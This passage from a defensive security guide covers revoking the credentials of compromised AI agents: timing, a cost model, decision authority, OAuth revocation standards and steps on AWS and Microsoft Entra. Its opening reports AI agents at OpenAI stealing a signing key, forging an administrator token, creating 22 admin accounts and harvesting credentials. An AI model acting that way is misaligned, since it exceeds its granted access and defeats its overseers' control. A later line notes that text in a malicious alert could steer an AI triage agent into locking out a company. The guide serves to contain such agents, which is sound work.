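If an intruder has a signing key, revoking the key is the first step, even though this also invalidates other agents' tokens. On 13 July, agents in OpenAI's own systems stole the key that an internal store of software packages used to sign its tokens. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found the key among files left by the earlier ones and used it to make a new administrator token, which the store accepted. Revoking administrator tokens one by one would have achieved little while the key still worked.

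The third step can also be larger than expected. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An investigation limited to the credentials OpenAI had issued to its agents would have missed all of them.

Some credentials don't fit this order. Nothing renews the support agent's model-provider key, so the engineer can revoke it at the start. If a thief is actively using a shared secret, the team has to revoke it at once and accept that the other programs that use it will stop.

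If there is no sign of misuse, a company can deliberately delay the last step, revoking the old credential. Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack* describes a 2026 attack in which intruders reached some of OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI revoked sessions and rotated credentials, but gave Mac users until 12 June to update their applications before it revoked the old signing certificates, which show that the software is genuine. It was replacing the certificates as a precaution, and revoking them immediately could have stopped the applications from working on customers' computers.

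Before cutting off any accounts, the team should check that none of them belongs to a responder. One person can then stop new credentials from being issued while another prepares the list for the third step.

### Revoking at once or observing first

Some responders prefer to leave an intruder's access in place for a while and watch. NIST tells organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly, and leaves the decision to them.

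People who want to observe first worry about losing evidence. A running agent's memory may contain the ticket that misled it and the plan it was following, and both can disappear when someone halts it. Responders can address most of this concern by copying the agent's memory and current instructions before they cut it off, which should take minutes. Issuer and service logs normally survive revocation. The Drift attackers deleted records of their database queries, but Larsen and colleagues found the logs intact. Hugging Face reconstructed its intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, using AI to do in hours what would usually have taken days. Commercial models refused the work because the log was full of attack commands, so the company had to use a model on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log on those servers.

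Hasty deletion is more likely to destroy evidence than revoking credentials. OpenAI preserved the files its agents had stored in an outside account before removing them, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. This was how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

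Revocation can also warn the intruder, who may respond to losing the repository token by switching to a credential the company has not found. This is a good reason not to revoke tokens one at a time over several days, but a much weaker reason not to revoke everything the intruder could have copied at once. Even then, the team will probably discover more of the intrusion later, so it has to keep searching. NIST warns that a superficial search can leave an incident running on other systems without the organisation's knowledge.

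Others want to wait because cutting off the agent would cause an outage. They may be right if the alert is weak and the agent does something essential, such as directing calls to an emergency service. The support agent's work is less urgent, and staff can answer tickets by hand for an afternoon. Narrowing its permissions may also stop the harm while most of the service continues.

The main argument for revoking credentials at once is that harm continues while people watch. A human intruder may sleep, or spend days deciding what to do next, which gives investigators time to learn something while little harm is done. The agents at Hugging Face never needed to pause, and they used each day to collect more credentials. A day spent watching them could have allowed far more harm than a day spent watching a person.

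Watching an intruder is safer if they can no longer reach real systems or data. NIST describes redirecting an attacker to a sandbox, an isolated environment where responders can monitor them. It advises discussing this with the legal department first, and warns that deliberately delaying containment can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or break into other systems. A sandbox suits a team that has already built and tested one, but most companies with a support agent have not. For them, the better default is to copy the agent's memory and then revoke its credentials.

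### Comparing the loss with the outage

A simple calculation can help when people disagree. Cut off access if

*p* × *L* × *h* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the credential or agent is compromised, *L* is the loss per hour if it is, *h* is the number of hours the company would otherwise wait, and *C* is the cost of the outage.

Suppose that three of the last fifteen alerts like this one were real, which gives a 0.2 probability that this one is. If it is real, the company expects to lose $50,000 an hour, and it would need two hours to find out. Stopping the agent would cost $5,000. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × $50,000 × 2 = $20,000, four times the cost of stopping the agent, so the company should cut the agent off.

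The answer looks comfortable, but each of these numbers is a guess. The table changes some of them and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of the outage | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $5,000 | Cut |
| Probability is 0.04 | $4,000 | $5,000 | Wait |
| Loss is $10,000 an hour | $4,000 | $5,000 | Wait |
| The team can find out in 20 minutes | $3,333 | $5,000 | Wait |
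| Outage costs $25,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | Wait |
| Probability, hourly loss and delay are all half as large | $2,500 | $5,000 | Wait |

The last change is the most worrying, because people under pressure could easily overestimate three numbers by a factor of two. The team can instead calculate how likely a compromise has to be before cutting access makes sense, which here is $5,000 ÷ ($50,000 × 2), or 5%. The team doesn't need to know whether the probability is 10% or 30% if everyone agrees that it is above 5%.

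The rule is slightly biased towards waiting. If the agent is compromised, the company will have to stop it eventually, so waiting saves the cost of the outage only when the alert is false. The expected saving is therefore $4,000 instead of $5,000 when the probability of compromise is 0.2, and only $1,000 when it is 0.8.

The rule also depends on a steady rate of loss, which is rare. At Hugging Face the agents' reach grew by the hour, so an estimate from the first hour would have been far too low. But a thief who has finished copying the customer database may do little further damage with the same token. Some losses are also hard to price. NIST wants decisions about incidents to consider privacy, safety and reputation as well as security, and a leaked medical record has no obvious cost per hour.

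The company can use the same calculation to decide how long to spend on evidence and whether to widen the cut. Spending six minutes copying the agent's memory adds 0.2 × $50,000 × 0.1 = $1,000 of expected loss, and the evidence may be well worth that. When considering a wider cut, the company should count only the extra loss it would prevent and the extra outage it would cause. If there is a 2% chance that the company's other agents are also compromised, with the same hourly loss and delay, stopping them prevents an expected loss of $2,000, which would not justify an extra outage costing $60,000. One suspicious request from a second agent could raise that 2% enough to justify stopping them.

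### Who may decide, and when a machine may

No calculation helps if the person who has made it has to wait for permission. NIST says that an incident response policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down systems, and that everyone with a duty in an incident should have the authority to carry it out. It notes that senior leaders may keep the decision on high-impact steps, such as shutting down a critical service. The company with the support agent could divide the authority like this:

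| Scope | Who may order it | If nobody can reach that person within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One token or one agent | Any responder on duty | Another responder on duty |
| All tokens of one type, or every agent built from one template | The incident lead | The responder on duty decides |
| All agents, or a vendor integration | The head of security | The incident lead decides |

The agent's owner should advise on what revoking its access will break but should not have a veto, because the owner may be asleep or reluctant to believe that the agent is at fault. Whoever is authorized to cut off the agent also needs the technical access to do so, which they may lack if only one engineer can revoke the model-provider key.

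Outside companies may also need authority to act. NIST advises organisations to define in contracts what a service provider may do on their behalf, and suggests they consider whether a cloud provider should be able to contain some incidents automatically. In August 2025 Salesforce disconnected Salesloft for all its customers at once. Companies that depend on such a connection should find out beforehand whether the platform can switch it off, and how their staff would work without it.

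OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing down who may pause or end such activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. For the support agent, waiting 30 minutes has an expected cost of 0.2 × $50,000 × 0.5 = $5,000, which equals the cost of the outage, so a longer limit would be hard to defend.

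An automatic trigger saves even that time. It is easiest to justify when its action is narrow and easy to reverse, and when the harm would be done before a person could respond. Suppose a rule suspends the support agent whenever it requests more than 500 customers' records in a minute. A person would take half an hour to respond to the same alert, and a real theft would cost $25,000 in that time. A brief suspension costs $600 in late replies, so the trigger pays for itself if more than about one alert in 42 is real.

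Automatically shutting down every agent is rarely justified, because a false alarm would be so disruptive. NIST suggests that organisations consider automating some containment, and recommends that people also be able to choose and carry out containment actions manually. A sensible division is to let software suspend one agent or revoke one exposed token, and to leave wider shutdowns and revocations to a person. OpenAI is working on a further safeguard that would end a test automatically if the people alerted do not respond within a short time.

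Anyone designing a trigger has to assume that outsiders will learn what sets it off. If a strange ticket can stop the support agent, a customer can easily disrupt the company by sending one, and false revocation requests can lock out legitimate users in the same way. When a trigger suspends the agent and alerts a person, that person can undo a false alarm in minutes, but the outage will last much longer if the trigger deletes the agent or revokes a secret that other programs share.

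## How a revocation reaches the service that must refuse the request

Suppose a responder presses "revoke" to cut off the support agent's access to the customer database. The authorization server records that the agent's tokens are no longer valid. But the agent sends its requests to the database, which will keep answering them until something causes it to reject the tokens.

### The path of one request

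A request for a customer's record goes through four steps:

1. The agent gets an access token from the authorization server, unless it already has one that works.
2. It sends the request and the token to the database, through the broker if the company has one.
3. The database checks the token.
4. If the token passes, the database returns the record.

At step 1, the authorization server can refuse to issue a new token, but the agent may still hold an old one. At step 2, the broker can refuse the agent immediately, but this doesn't stop a thief who has a copy of the token and can reach the database directly. Only the check at step 3 covers every copy of the token.

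If the token is a bare identifier, the database finds the revocation when it looks the token up. If the token is self-contained, the database only checks the signature against the issuer's public key. Insinuator's security blog post *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* points out that a revocation recorded at the issuer therefore never reaches the database.

Even a perfect check applies only to new requests. A large export that began a second before the revocation may run to its end.

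### Asking the issuer on every request

The most direct solution is for the database to ask the authorization server about each token it receives, which is known as introspection. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, set out how this works in RFC 7662, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF):

1. The database sends the agent's token to the authorization server, along with credentials of its own. Without that second requirement, an attacker could use the service to test guessed tokens.
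2. The authorization server checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it and whether this database may accept it.
3. The authorization server replies that the token is active or inactive. For an active token it can add details such as the permissions and expiry time.
4. The database answers the agent's request or refuses it.

The database can also query the authorization server about a self-contained token, as long as that server can read the token or has kept a record of it. If the token is inactive, the reply should not include the reason, so the database's logs will show that it refused the agent but not whether the token was revoked or had simply expired. Responders have to look that up in the authorization server's logs.

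With introspection, every request causes a second one to check the token. A thousand agents as busy as the support agent would generate 10,000 checks a second. The database can reduce this load by reusing each reply for a while, but Richer warns that a revoked token may continue to work during that time. If the database reuses each reply for 30 seconds, the load falls to about 33 checks a second, but a revoked agent can make up to 300 more requests. Highly sensitive systems can turn this caching off. The company could also turn it off only for the most harmful actions, such as exporting many records at once.

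When the authorization server is offline, the database cannot check a token it has not checked recently. Rejecting such tokens soon stops every agent, but accepting them lets an attacker keep using a revoked token by overloading the authorization server. For a database of customers' personal details, rejecting them is the better choice, and the company should test this behavior before an incident.

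### Revoking a named token

Introspection helps only if someone has told the authorization server that the token is no longer valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) provides a standard way to do this. The application sends the token to the authorization server, which confirms that it issued the token to that application and then invalidates it.

The standard was designed for cleanup, such as when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say it is not meant to defend against token theft. This causes difficulty in an incident because only the application that received a token may ask for its revocation, so a responder needs both the agent's credentials and the token. If someone has already wiped the agent's machine, the responder may have neither and will need an administrator to withdraw the grant another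 way.

Second, a responder can receive a success reply without having revoked the intended token. The server returns code 200 both for a token it has just revoked and for one it does not recognise, on the reasoning that an invalid token needs no further action. A responder who leaves off the last character when copying the refresh token will see a success message while the real token still works. Code 503 means that the service is unavailable, so the responder has to assume the token is still valid and try again.

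Responders should revoke the refresh token first. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When a responder revokes a refresh token, a server that supports both kinds of revocation should also invalidate all access tokens from the same grant. If the responder revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token working, and the agent can then get a new access token at once.

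Resend, an email-sending service, does not support revoking access tokens, so a revocation request marked as being for an access token fails, according to its developer guide *Revoke Token*.

Even when the server invalidates both tokens, the change may reach some of its machines later than others, and it will not reach a database that checks self-contained tokens without contacting the server.

### Waiting for a self-contained token to expire

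Once the authorization server refuses to renew the agent's access, the company can wait for the last access token to expire. This takes up to an hour for the support agent's database token, and up to 90 minutes in the Microsoft system that Insinuator examined. Waiting creates no extra load, and it works even when the authorization server is offline, because the expiry time is in the token.

The method depends on the database's clock. If the clock is ten minutes slow, the token lasts ten minutes longer than it should.

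### Publishing a list of revoked tokens

A status list lets the database learn of revocations without asking about each token separately. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a row of bits with one place for each token. When the authorization server issues a token, it writes the list's address and the token's place number into the token. A 0 in that place means the token is valid, and a 1 means it is revoked. Lists with two bits per token can also mark a token as suspended, which suits an agent that may soon return to service.

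The database uses the list in this order:

1. It checks the token's signature and expiry time as usual, and rejects the token if either is wrong.
2. It downloads the list, or uses a recent copy.
3. It checks the list's own signature and expiry time.
4. It looks up the token's place and rejects the token if the status is not valid.

If any of these checks fails, the database should reject the token. The lists are small because they compress well. A list covering a million tokens, 1% of them revoked, takes up 13.7 kilobytes, compared with about 158 kilobytes for a plain list of the revoked tokens' identifiers.

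The drawback is delay. Each list can state how long a service should wait before checking for a newer version. Suppose the authorization server publishes a list every five minutes and sets this wait to five minutes. If a responder revokes the agent's token just after the 12:00 list comes out, the revocation first appears in the 12:05 list. If the database downloaded the 12:00 list at 12:04 and waits five minutes from then, it will not see the revocation until 12:09. In the worst case, the delay is almost ten minutes. Looker and colleagues recommend counting the wait from the download because this spreads out the load, but they also allow services to count from publication, which would cut the worst case here to about five minutes. The company should count from publication for the customer database.

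The wait can also be long. A sample list in the specification sets it to 12 hours, which may be reasonable for a digital driving licence but is far too long for an agent involved in an incident.

If the authorization server goes offline, the database can keep using its last copy of the list only until the list expires. The company therefore has to decide how long its agents should be able to work while the database relies on an old list.

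Status lists are close to becoming a formal standard. In November 2026 the specification was in the queue for final editing and publication. A company that adopts it will still need another way to handle older tokens, because a token issued without a place on a list can't be given one later.

### Replacing the signing key

All of the methods so far deal with particular tokens. Replacing the issuer's signing key invalidates every self-contained token signed with it:

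1. The authorization server creates a new pair of keys and publishes the new public key.
2. It begins to sign tokens with the new private key.
3. It removes the old public key from the list it publishes.
4. Each service downloads the new list and drops the old key.
5. Tokens signed with the old key now fail the signature check.

Access continues until step 4 is complete at every service. Services usually keep copies of public keys to avoid downloading them for each request. A developer may also have written the old key into a service's settings, where nothing will update it. The company needs a list of the services that accept its tokens and a way to make each one refresh its keys.

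This is the right response when someone has stolen the signing key, but a poor way to stop one agent. Every other agent has to get a new token at the same time, which could overload the authorization server. The support agent will also get a new token unless responders have already blocked it. Credentials that the key did not sign will still work, including the repository token and, usually, refresh tokens that the server looks up in its own records.

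### Sending security events to services

The authorization server can also send a message to each service when a responder revokes something. In 2025 the OpenID Foundation approved final standards for doing this. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* describes them as the first global standards of their kind. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) specifies how to deliver the messages. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, or CAEP (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines what several of them mean, including "Session Revoked".

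For the support agent, the process would work like this:

1. Before any incident, the database sets up a stream with the authorization server and lists the types of event it wants.
2. A responder revokes the agent's access.
3. The authorization server signs a "Session Revoked" event that identifies the agent or its session.
4. It sends the event to the database straight away, or the database collects it the next time it polls for new events.
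5. The database checks the signature and ends the matching sessions.

The load is low because messages are sent only when something changes. Delivery can also be fast. In Insinuator's small test of Microsoft's version, most revocations took between a few seconds and five minutes. However, only 33 of the 740 services that Insinuator could check showed any support for it.

A service that receives a revocation event is not guaranteed to refuse the agent's request. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each organisation decide how to respond to events, from treating them as information to enforcing them. A database can log a "Session Revoked" event, continue to answer the agent, and still comply with the framework, so the company has to ask the database's supplier what the product does with the event.

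Events can also get lost. The sender should hold events for later while a stream is paused, but it may drop some, and it keeps none while a stream is disabled. The sender can set a time limit after which it pauses, disables or deletes an inactive stream. Receiving pushed events doesn't count as activity, so a database that only receives events this way could lose its stream.

Revocations are rare, so a broken stream can look like a quiet one. To tell them apart, the database can request a test message, called a verification event. Hourly requests would reveal a broken stream before an incident, and each request also counts as activity. If the issuer offers introspection, the database should use it after any interruption to check the tokens it has been accepting.

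Identifying the agent correctly is another problem. The framework covers "human or robotic principals", but suppliers may support only part of it. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft that sets minimum requirements for products to work together, requires two ways of identifying the subject of such an event: an email address, or an account identifier and the name of its issuer. The second can identify an agent that has its own account. If the support agent works under the support manager's account, both identify the manager, and the event may end the manager's sessions too.

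The same draft lets a product comply if it handles any one of three types of event. A supplier can claim compliance for a product that reports changes in device security but can't revoke a session.

### The Global Token Revocation draft

In an incident, responders often know whose access they want to end but do not have the tokens. Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposed a way for an outside system, such as an incident-response tool or a company's sign-in provider, to revoke everything belonging to one user. The request contains only an identifier for the user, such as an email address, and proof that the sender is allowed to make it. The authorization server then has three duties:

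- It must revoke all of the user's active refresh tokens.
- It should invalidate the user's access tokens, although Parecki accepts that this may not be technically feasible.
- It must make the user sign in again before it issues any new tokens.

A server that accepts a revocation request replies with code 204, which means only that revocation has begun. A large service may store tokens in several places and need more time to finish, and it can send the reply even if it never revokes access tokens. A responder who takes 204 to mean that revocation is complete may move on while the agent is still copying records.

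The February 2026 version of the draft added a way to confirm that a revocation is complete. Once the authorization server has revoked all the user's tokens and begun to enforce the new sign-in, it can optionally send a "Session Revoked" event to whoever made the request. Both sides have to set up the event stream beforehand. The draft defines no standard way for a server to advertise that it sends these events, so responders have to check the server's documentation.

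The draft is unclear about when a server that can't revoke access tokens should send the event. On a strict reading, the server would wait until the last access token expires, but a developer could reasonably send the event once the refresh tokens are gone. The company should ask the supplier which its product does. Even a correct event describes only the authorization server's records, so a database still relying on an old introspection reply may accept the token for a little longer.

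Parecki's draft expired in late August 2026. Its IETF page shows that it was an individual's draft that the IETF had not endorsed, and in late November the page listed no replacement. Someone may be developing the idea under another title. Until a standard exists, two products that offer "global revocation" may behave differently, so each one needs testing.

### Signing in again when there is no user

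The third duty in the draft is written for a person who will sign in again. Its effect on an agent depends on whose authority the agent is using.

The support agent reads the customer database under a grant from the support manager, so responders would have to name the manager in the request. The server would revoke the agent's refresh token, which the agent could not replace without the manager, and the refresh tokens of the manager's other applications, including any other agents the manager has approved. The manager would then have to sign in everywhere again, possibly during the incident, and might approve a familiar request from the support agent out of habit. The draft doesn't require the server to delete the manager's earlier approval, so a server might not ask for approval again. Responders should withdraw the database grant itself and warn the manager not to approve a new one.

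An agent that signs in as itself, with its own secret, usually has no refresh token, since it can request a new access token whenever it needs one. The first duty therefore has nothing to act on, and the second is optional. The third depends on what the server accepts as signing in again. If presenting the secret is enough, the agent can do that within a second, so the server could follow the draft and reply with 204 while the agent keeps working almost without interruption. A server that lists only human users might reply with 404 because it could not find the user, and the responder would at least know that the request had failed.

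If the server demands an interactive sign-in instead, the agent stays locked out until a person signs in. Responders want this during an incident, but the agent may remain offline all weekend because nobody knows it needs a sign-in. A better rule for agents would have the server refuse the old secret and require the agent's owner to approve a new one. The draft has no such rule, so the company has to implement it by suspending the agent's account at the authorization server.

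South also describes agents that alternate between working under their own authority and acting for a user. Revoking the user's tokens would stop only part of such an agent's work. South notes that long tasks may outlast an agent's first access token, so a global revocation may interrupt a task partway through. If the support agent has recorded a refund but not yet paid it, somebody has to finish or reverse it by hand.

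### The power to lock everyone out

Anyone who can revoke access can also use that power to attack the company. An intruder who controls the incident-response tool could revoke every employee's tokens, then continue the attack while the responders try to sign in again. Parecki recognises this as a new means of denial of service, an attack that stops legitimate users from working.

The harm an attacker can do by sending revocation requests depends on how much one request can revoke. Under RFC 7009, the attacker needs a valid token and usually the credentials of the application it was issued to. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that someone with both could do far more damage by using the token than by revoking it. Under the Global Token Revocation draft, an attacker with the right credential needs only a list of email addresses to revoke those users' tokens.

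Parecki's draft includes several safeguards:

- The authorization server must authenticate every request.
- The credential should allow revocation and nothing else, and no other credential should include that permission.
- Where a server has several corporate customers, each customer's credential should work only for its own users.
- Each connected application should have a separate credential, so that a malicious application that receives one can't use it elsewhere.
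- The recommended proof is a signed message that names the exact address it is for, carries a unique number and lasts about five minutes. An attacker who copies one can't send it to another server, and a server that remembers the number will reject a second use.

These measures limit who can send a request and whose users it can affect, but not how many of the company's own users a stolen credential can lock out. Parecki notes that such an attack would stand out in the logs because so many tokens would disappear in a short time, but by then the people who read the logs may have lost access too. The company can add its own limit, such as requiring a second person's approval after ten revocations in a minute. It should also ensure that this credential cannot lock out its break-glass accounts.

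The draft also recommends that a sign-in provider sign revocation requests with the same private key it uses to vouch for users. This saves work, because the authorization server already has the matching public key. But anyone who steals that key can then both impersonate users and lock them out. A separate key would be safer, but it would be one more key to manage.

Security events have the same weakness. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale allow a "Session Revoked" event to apply to every session that matches its description. An event that names a user, a device and a company ends few sessions, but one that names only the company could end every session at that company. Omitting the user and device by mistake could therefore have the same effect as an attack, so a service should hold unusually broad events until a person confirms them.

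An AI agent that sorts security alerts should not hold an unrestricted revocation credential, because text in a malicious alert could cause it to lock out the whole company.

### Combining the methods

For the customer database, the company could use 15-minute access tokens, security events to end most sessions sooner, and introspection without caching for bulk exports. If an event doesn't arrive, the agent can read individual records for at most 15 more minutes but can't start a bulk export. The table applies only if responders have already stopped the agent from getting new tokens.

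| Method | Speed | Load | Reach | If the issuer is offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection (RFC 7662) | The next request, or when a saved reply runs out | One check per request, fewer with caching | Tokens the issuer can look up, at services that ask | The service has to reject tokens or accept them unchecked |
| Revoking a named token (RFC 7009) | Almost immediate at the issuer; elsewhere it depends on how each service checks tokens | One request per token | One token, and sometimes others from the same grant | Nobody can revoke the token |
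| Expiry | Up to the token's full lifetime | None | Every copy of the token | Works normally |
| Status list | Usually minutes, depending on how often the list changes | One small download per service at each update | Tokens issued with a place on a list | The service uses its last copy until that expires |
| Replacing the signing key | When each service drops the old key | Every agent needs a new token at once | Every self-contained token signed with the key | Someone has to remove the old key from each service by hand |
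| Security events (Shared Signals and CAEP) | Seconds to minutes | One message per service for each revocation | Services with a working stream that act on the event | No events arrive, and services continue to accept the token |
| Global Token Revocation (expired draft) | Refresh tokens soon after the 204 reply; access tokens possibly not until they expire | One request per user | All of one user's tokens from one issuer | Nobody can make the request |

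## Revoking access on AWS, Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Okta

Responders mostly revoke access through the control panels of the platforms they use, and similar buttons can have different effects on different platforms. When an administrator disables a program's account on Google Cloud, Google rejects even the tokens the program already holds. Disabling an application in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in and permissions system, only stops it from getting new tokens, so its current tokens may work for another hour or more.

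Suppose the support agent's cloud role is on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Entra issues its tokens for the customer database, and the company keeps its code on GitHub and buys its language model from a separate provider. Another company might use Google Cloud instead of AWS, or Okta's sign-in system instead of Entra.

### AWS: ending a role's sessions

When a program starts a session under a role, which AWS calls assuming the role, it receives temporary credentials. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* gives the steps for ending all of a role's current sessions:

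1. Open the IAM console, where AWS customers manage identities and permissions, and choose "Roles".
2. Choose the name of the agent's role.
3. Open the "Revoke sessions" tab and choose "Revoke active sessions".
4. Tick the box to acknowledge the effect, then confirm.

The button works by attaching a new policy to the role, so the responder needs the PutRolePolicy permission for it. If a responder confirms at 02:10:00 UTC on 5 December, the policy looks roughly like this:

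```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": { "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-05T02:10:30Z" }
    }
  }]
}
```

The statement denies every action on every resource, but only to sessions that meet the condition. `aws:TokenIssueTime` is the time when AWS created a session's temporary credentials. AWS compares it with the cut-off each time the agent makes a request, so it denies requests from sessions created before the cut-off even if their credentials have not expired.

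The cut-off is about 30 seconds in the future because the policy takes time to reach every AWS region, and a program could start a new session in the meantime. The policy does not affect sessions that start after the cut-off, so if the support agent starts a new session whenever its old one fails, the button will lock it out for only about 30 seconds.

Responders therefore must first remove the agent's right to assume the role. Each role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it, and changing this list requires a different permission, UpdateAssumeRolePolicy. The change may take a few minutes to take effect, so the agent could still start one more session after the cut-off. The cloud team should press "Revoke active sessions" again a few minutes later to move the cut-off forward.

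If only the agent and its sub-agents use the role, the team can also block the role entirely. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes a ready-made policy, AWSDenyAll, that denies everything to every session of a role, old or new. The team should still revoke the old sessions, because any that have not expired will work again once somebody removes the policy. Only taking away the role's permissions is weaker, because a resource such as a storage bucket can have its own policy that grants the role access. AWS advises adding an explicit denial to that policy too.

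Revoking a role's sessions does not affect long-term access keys, which belong to IAM users (permanent accounts). Requests signed with these keys have no `aws:TokenIssueTime` for the condition to test. If the agent's role had permission to create users or keys, the team has to look for new ones and deactivate each key separately, which requires the UpdateAccessKey permission.

A program can use one role's session to assume a second role, which AWS calls role chaining. AWS warns on its security blog that the second role's credentials keep working after an administrator blocks the first role. If the refund sub-agent reaches the payment system through its own role, the team has to revoke that role's sessions too.

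The company can prepare for this by giving each session a source identity, a name that nobody can change during the session and carries over into any further roles the session takes on. If the support agent's sessions all have the source identity "support-agent", one policy that denies this name will stop them under every role. An administrator can apply the policy across the company's AWS accounts, except for the management account that controls the others, which needs its own copy. Other programs that use the same roles can keep working.

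"Revoke active sessions" is less selective because it interrupts everyone using the role. Legitimate programs then need new sessions, and some may keep failing because the AWS command-line tool stores old credentials until they expire. Deleting the stored credentials fixes this. Nobody can revoke sessions of a service-linked role, which belongs to an AWS service. Administrators have to use IAM Identity Center, AWS's single sign-on service, to revoke sessions that come from it.

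### Microsoft Entra: one agent, its blueprint or all agents

Entra can give each AI agent its own identity. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* (a tenant is one organisation's area within Entra) sets out how to stop a single agent:

1. Sign in to the Entra admin center as at least an Agent ID Administrator.
2. Open "Entra ID", then "Agents", then "Agent identities".
3. Select the agent and choose "Disable".

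Disabling an agent prevents it from getting new tokens but keeps its record for the investigation. An agent's sponsor, an employee named as responsible for it, can also disable it from a self-service portal. According to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, this has the same effect, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable the agent. If the support manager is the sponsor, the manager could disable the agent at two in the morning but could not re-enable it before the responders were ready.

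Disabling one agent may not be enough if somebody has stolen the credential behind it. Entra creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint, and Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that only the blueprint holds a credential. To act as an agent, software first uses this credential to get a token for the blueprint, then exchanges that token for one in the agent's name. A blueprint can have up to 250 agents in each tenant. If responders disable only one, a thief with the blueprint's credential can still act as any of the others.

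The thief may also be able to create new agents, because Microsoft automatically gives every blueprint permission to do so in each tenant where the blueprint is installed. Administrators cannot withdraw this permission, so they have to disable or remove the blueprint principal, which represents the blueprint in that tenant.

An Agent ID Administrator can stop every agent built from a blueprint by selecting the blueprint under "Agent blueprints" and disabling it. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* records that the button now reads "Disable in all tenants" and that using it can make related agents fail in other organisations. If the company supplies its support agent to customers, their copies could stop too. The team has to delete the stolen credential from the blueprint before re-enabling it.

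A company that uses another organisation's blueprint can remove it from its own tenant but, as Datadog Security Labs point out, cannot manage the blueprint's credentials. The publisher has to replace any stolen credentials.

Deleting a blueprint is a poor way to handle an emergency. Microsoft deletes its agents in a background task, which may run hours or days later. The company then has 30 days to restore any agents it wants back, and must restore each one individually.

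### Blocking all agents by policy

An administrator can block all agents in a tenant without changing any of their records. Conditional Access is a set of rules that Entra applies when a person or program requests a token, and Microsoft describes three policies for this purpose:

- The first blocks agents that sign in as themselves.
- The second blocks agents that have user accounts of their own, with mailboxes and access to chats.
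- The third blocks people from signing in to agents, and is meant to stop agents from acting for them.

Creating these policies requires at least the Conditional Access Administrator role. Microsoft recommends running them first in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have blocked without blocking it. Responders have no time for this during an incident, so the company should create the policies in advance, leave them in report-only mode and read the results. An administrator then only has to switch them on in an emergency. The company also has to check that its licence includes these controls, because Microsoft has changed which licences do.

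The policies apply only when Entra issues a token, so agents can keep using the tokens they already have. Some older agents run under ordinary service principals, the accounts that Entra gives to applications, rather than agent identities, so policies aimed at agent identities don't apply to them.

Administrators can stop such an agent as they would any other application. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* describes how a Cloud Application Administrator finds the application under "App registrations" and chooses "Deactivate". This blocks new tokens everywhere the application is installed but leaves existing ones valid until they expire. An owner of the application can reactivate it, so Microsoft advises removing any other owners first.

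The support agent reads the customer database under the support manager's grant, so its token names the manager as the subject. According to Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities*, a policy for this kind of access has to apply to users, so the first policy would not stop the agent from reading the database. The third policy blocks sign-ins to agents, but the support agent already has a refresh token from an old approval. The company should disable the agent's identity and withdraw the manager's grant.

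### Which services honour continuous access evaluation

Continuous access evaluation is Microsoft's system for ending access before a token expires, using the kind of security events described earlier. It covers much less for applications than for people. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* gives these limits:

- It works only for requests to Microsoft Graph, through which programs reach email, files and other Microsoft 365 data.
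- It supports the service principals of applications that a company has built for its own use.
- It does not support managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft's Azure cloud creates and replaces automatically.
- It responds when an administrator disables or deletes the service principal, or when Microsoft's risk detection rates it as high risk.
- The application has to declare that it can handle these interruptions.

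Agent identities are a kind of service principal, but the list does not mention them, so a company should assume that its agents' tokens will stay valid until they expire unless a test shows otherwise.

Microsoft is extending continuous access evaluation for people's sign-ins to more services. It added Azure DevOps, its service for software developers, in 2025 and Power Platform, its tools for building simple applications, in August 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). But Insinuator found no support in Azure Resource Manager, which controls a customer's servers and other cloud resources, or in Azure's storage for files and keys. If an agent holds a token for one of these, disabling its account won't revoke the token before it expires.

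Someone with a stolen refresh token can also avoid continuous access evaluation by requesting an ordinary access token, because each program chooses whether to request one that supports it. A drawback of the tokens that do support it is that they can last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. In Insinuator's test, only 7 of the 33 supporting services issued tokens that long, and administrators can restore the normal lifetime by setting a sign-in frequency in Conditional Access.

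For applications that do use Microsoft Graph, an administrator can also mark the service principal as compromised. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals*, this triggers immediate revocation. A policy that blocks risky service principals should accompany this step, or the application may sign in again.

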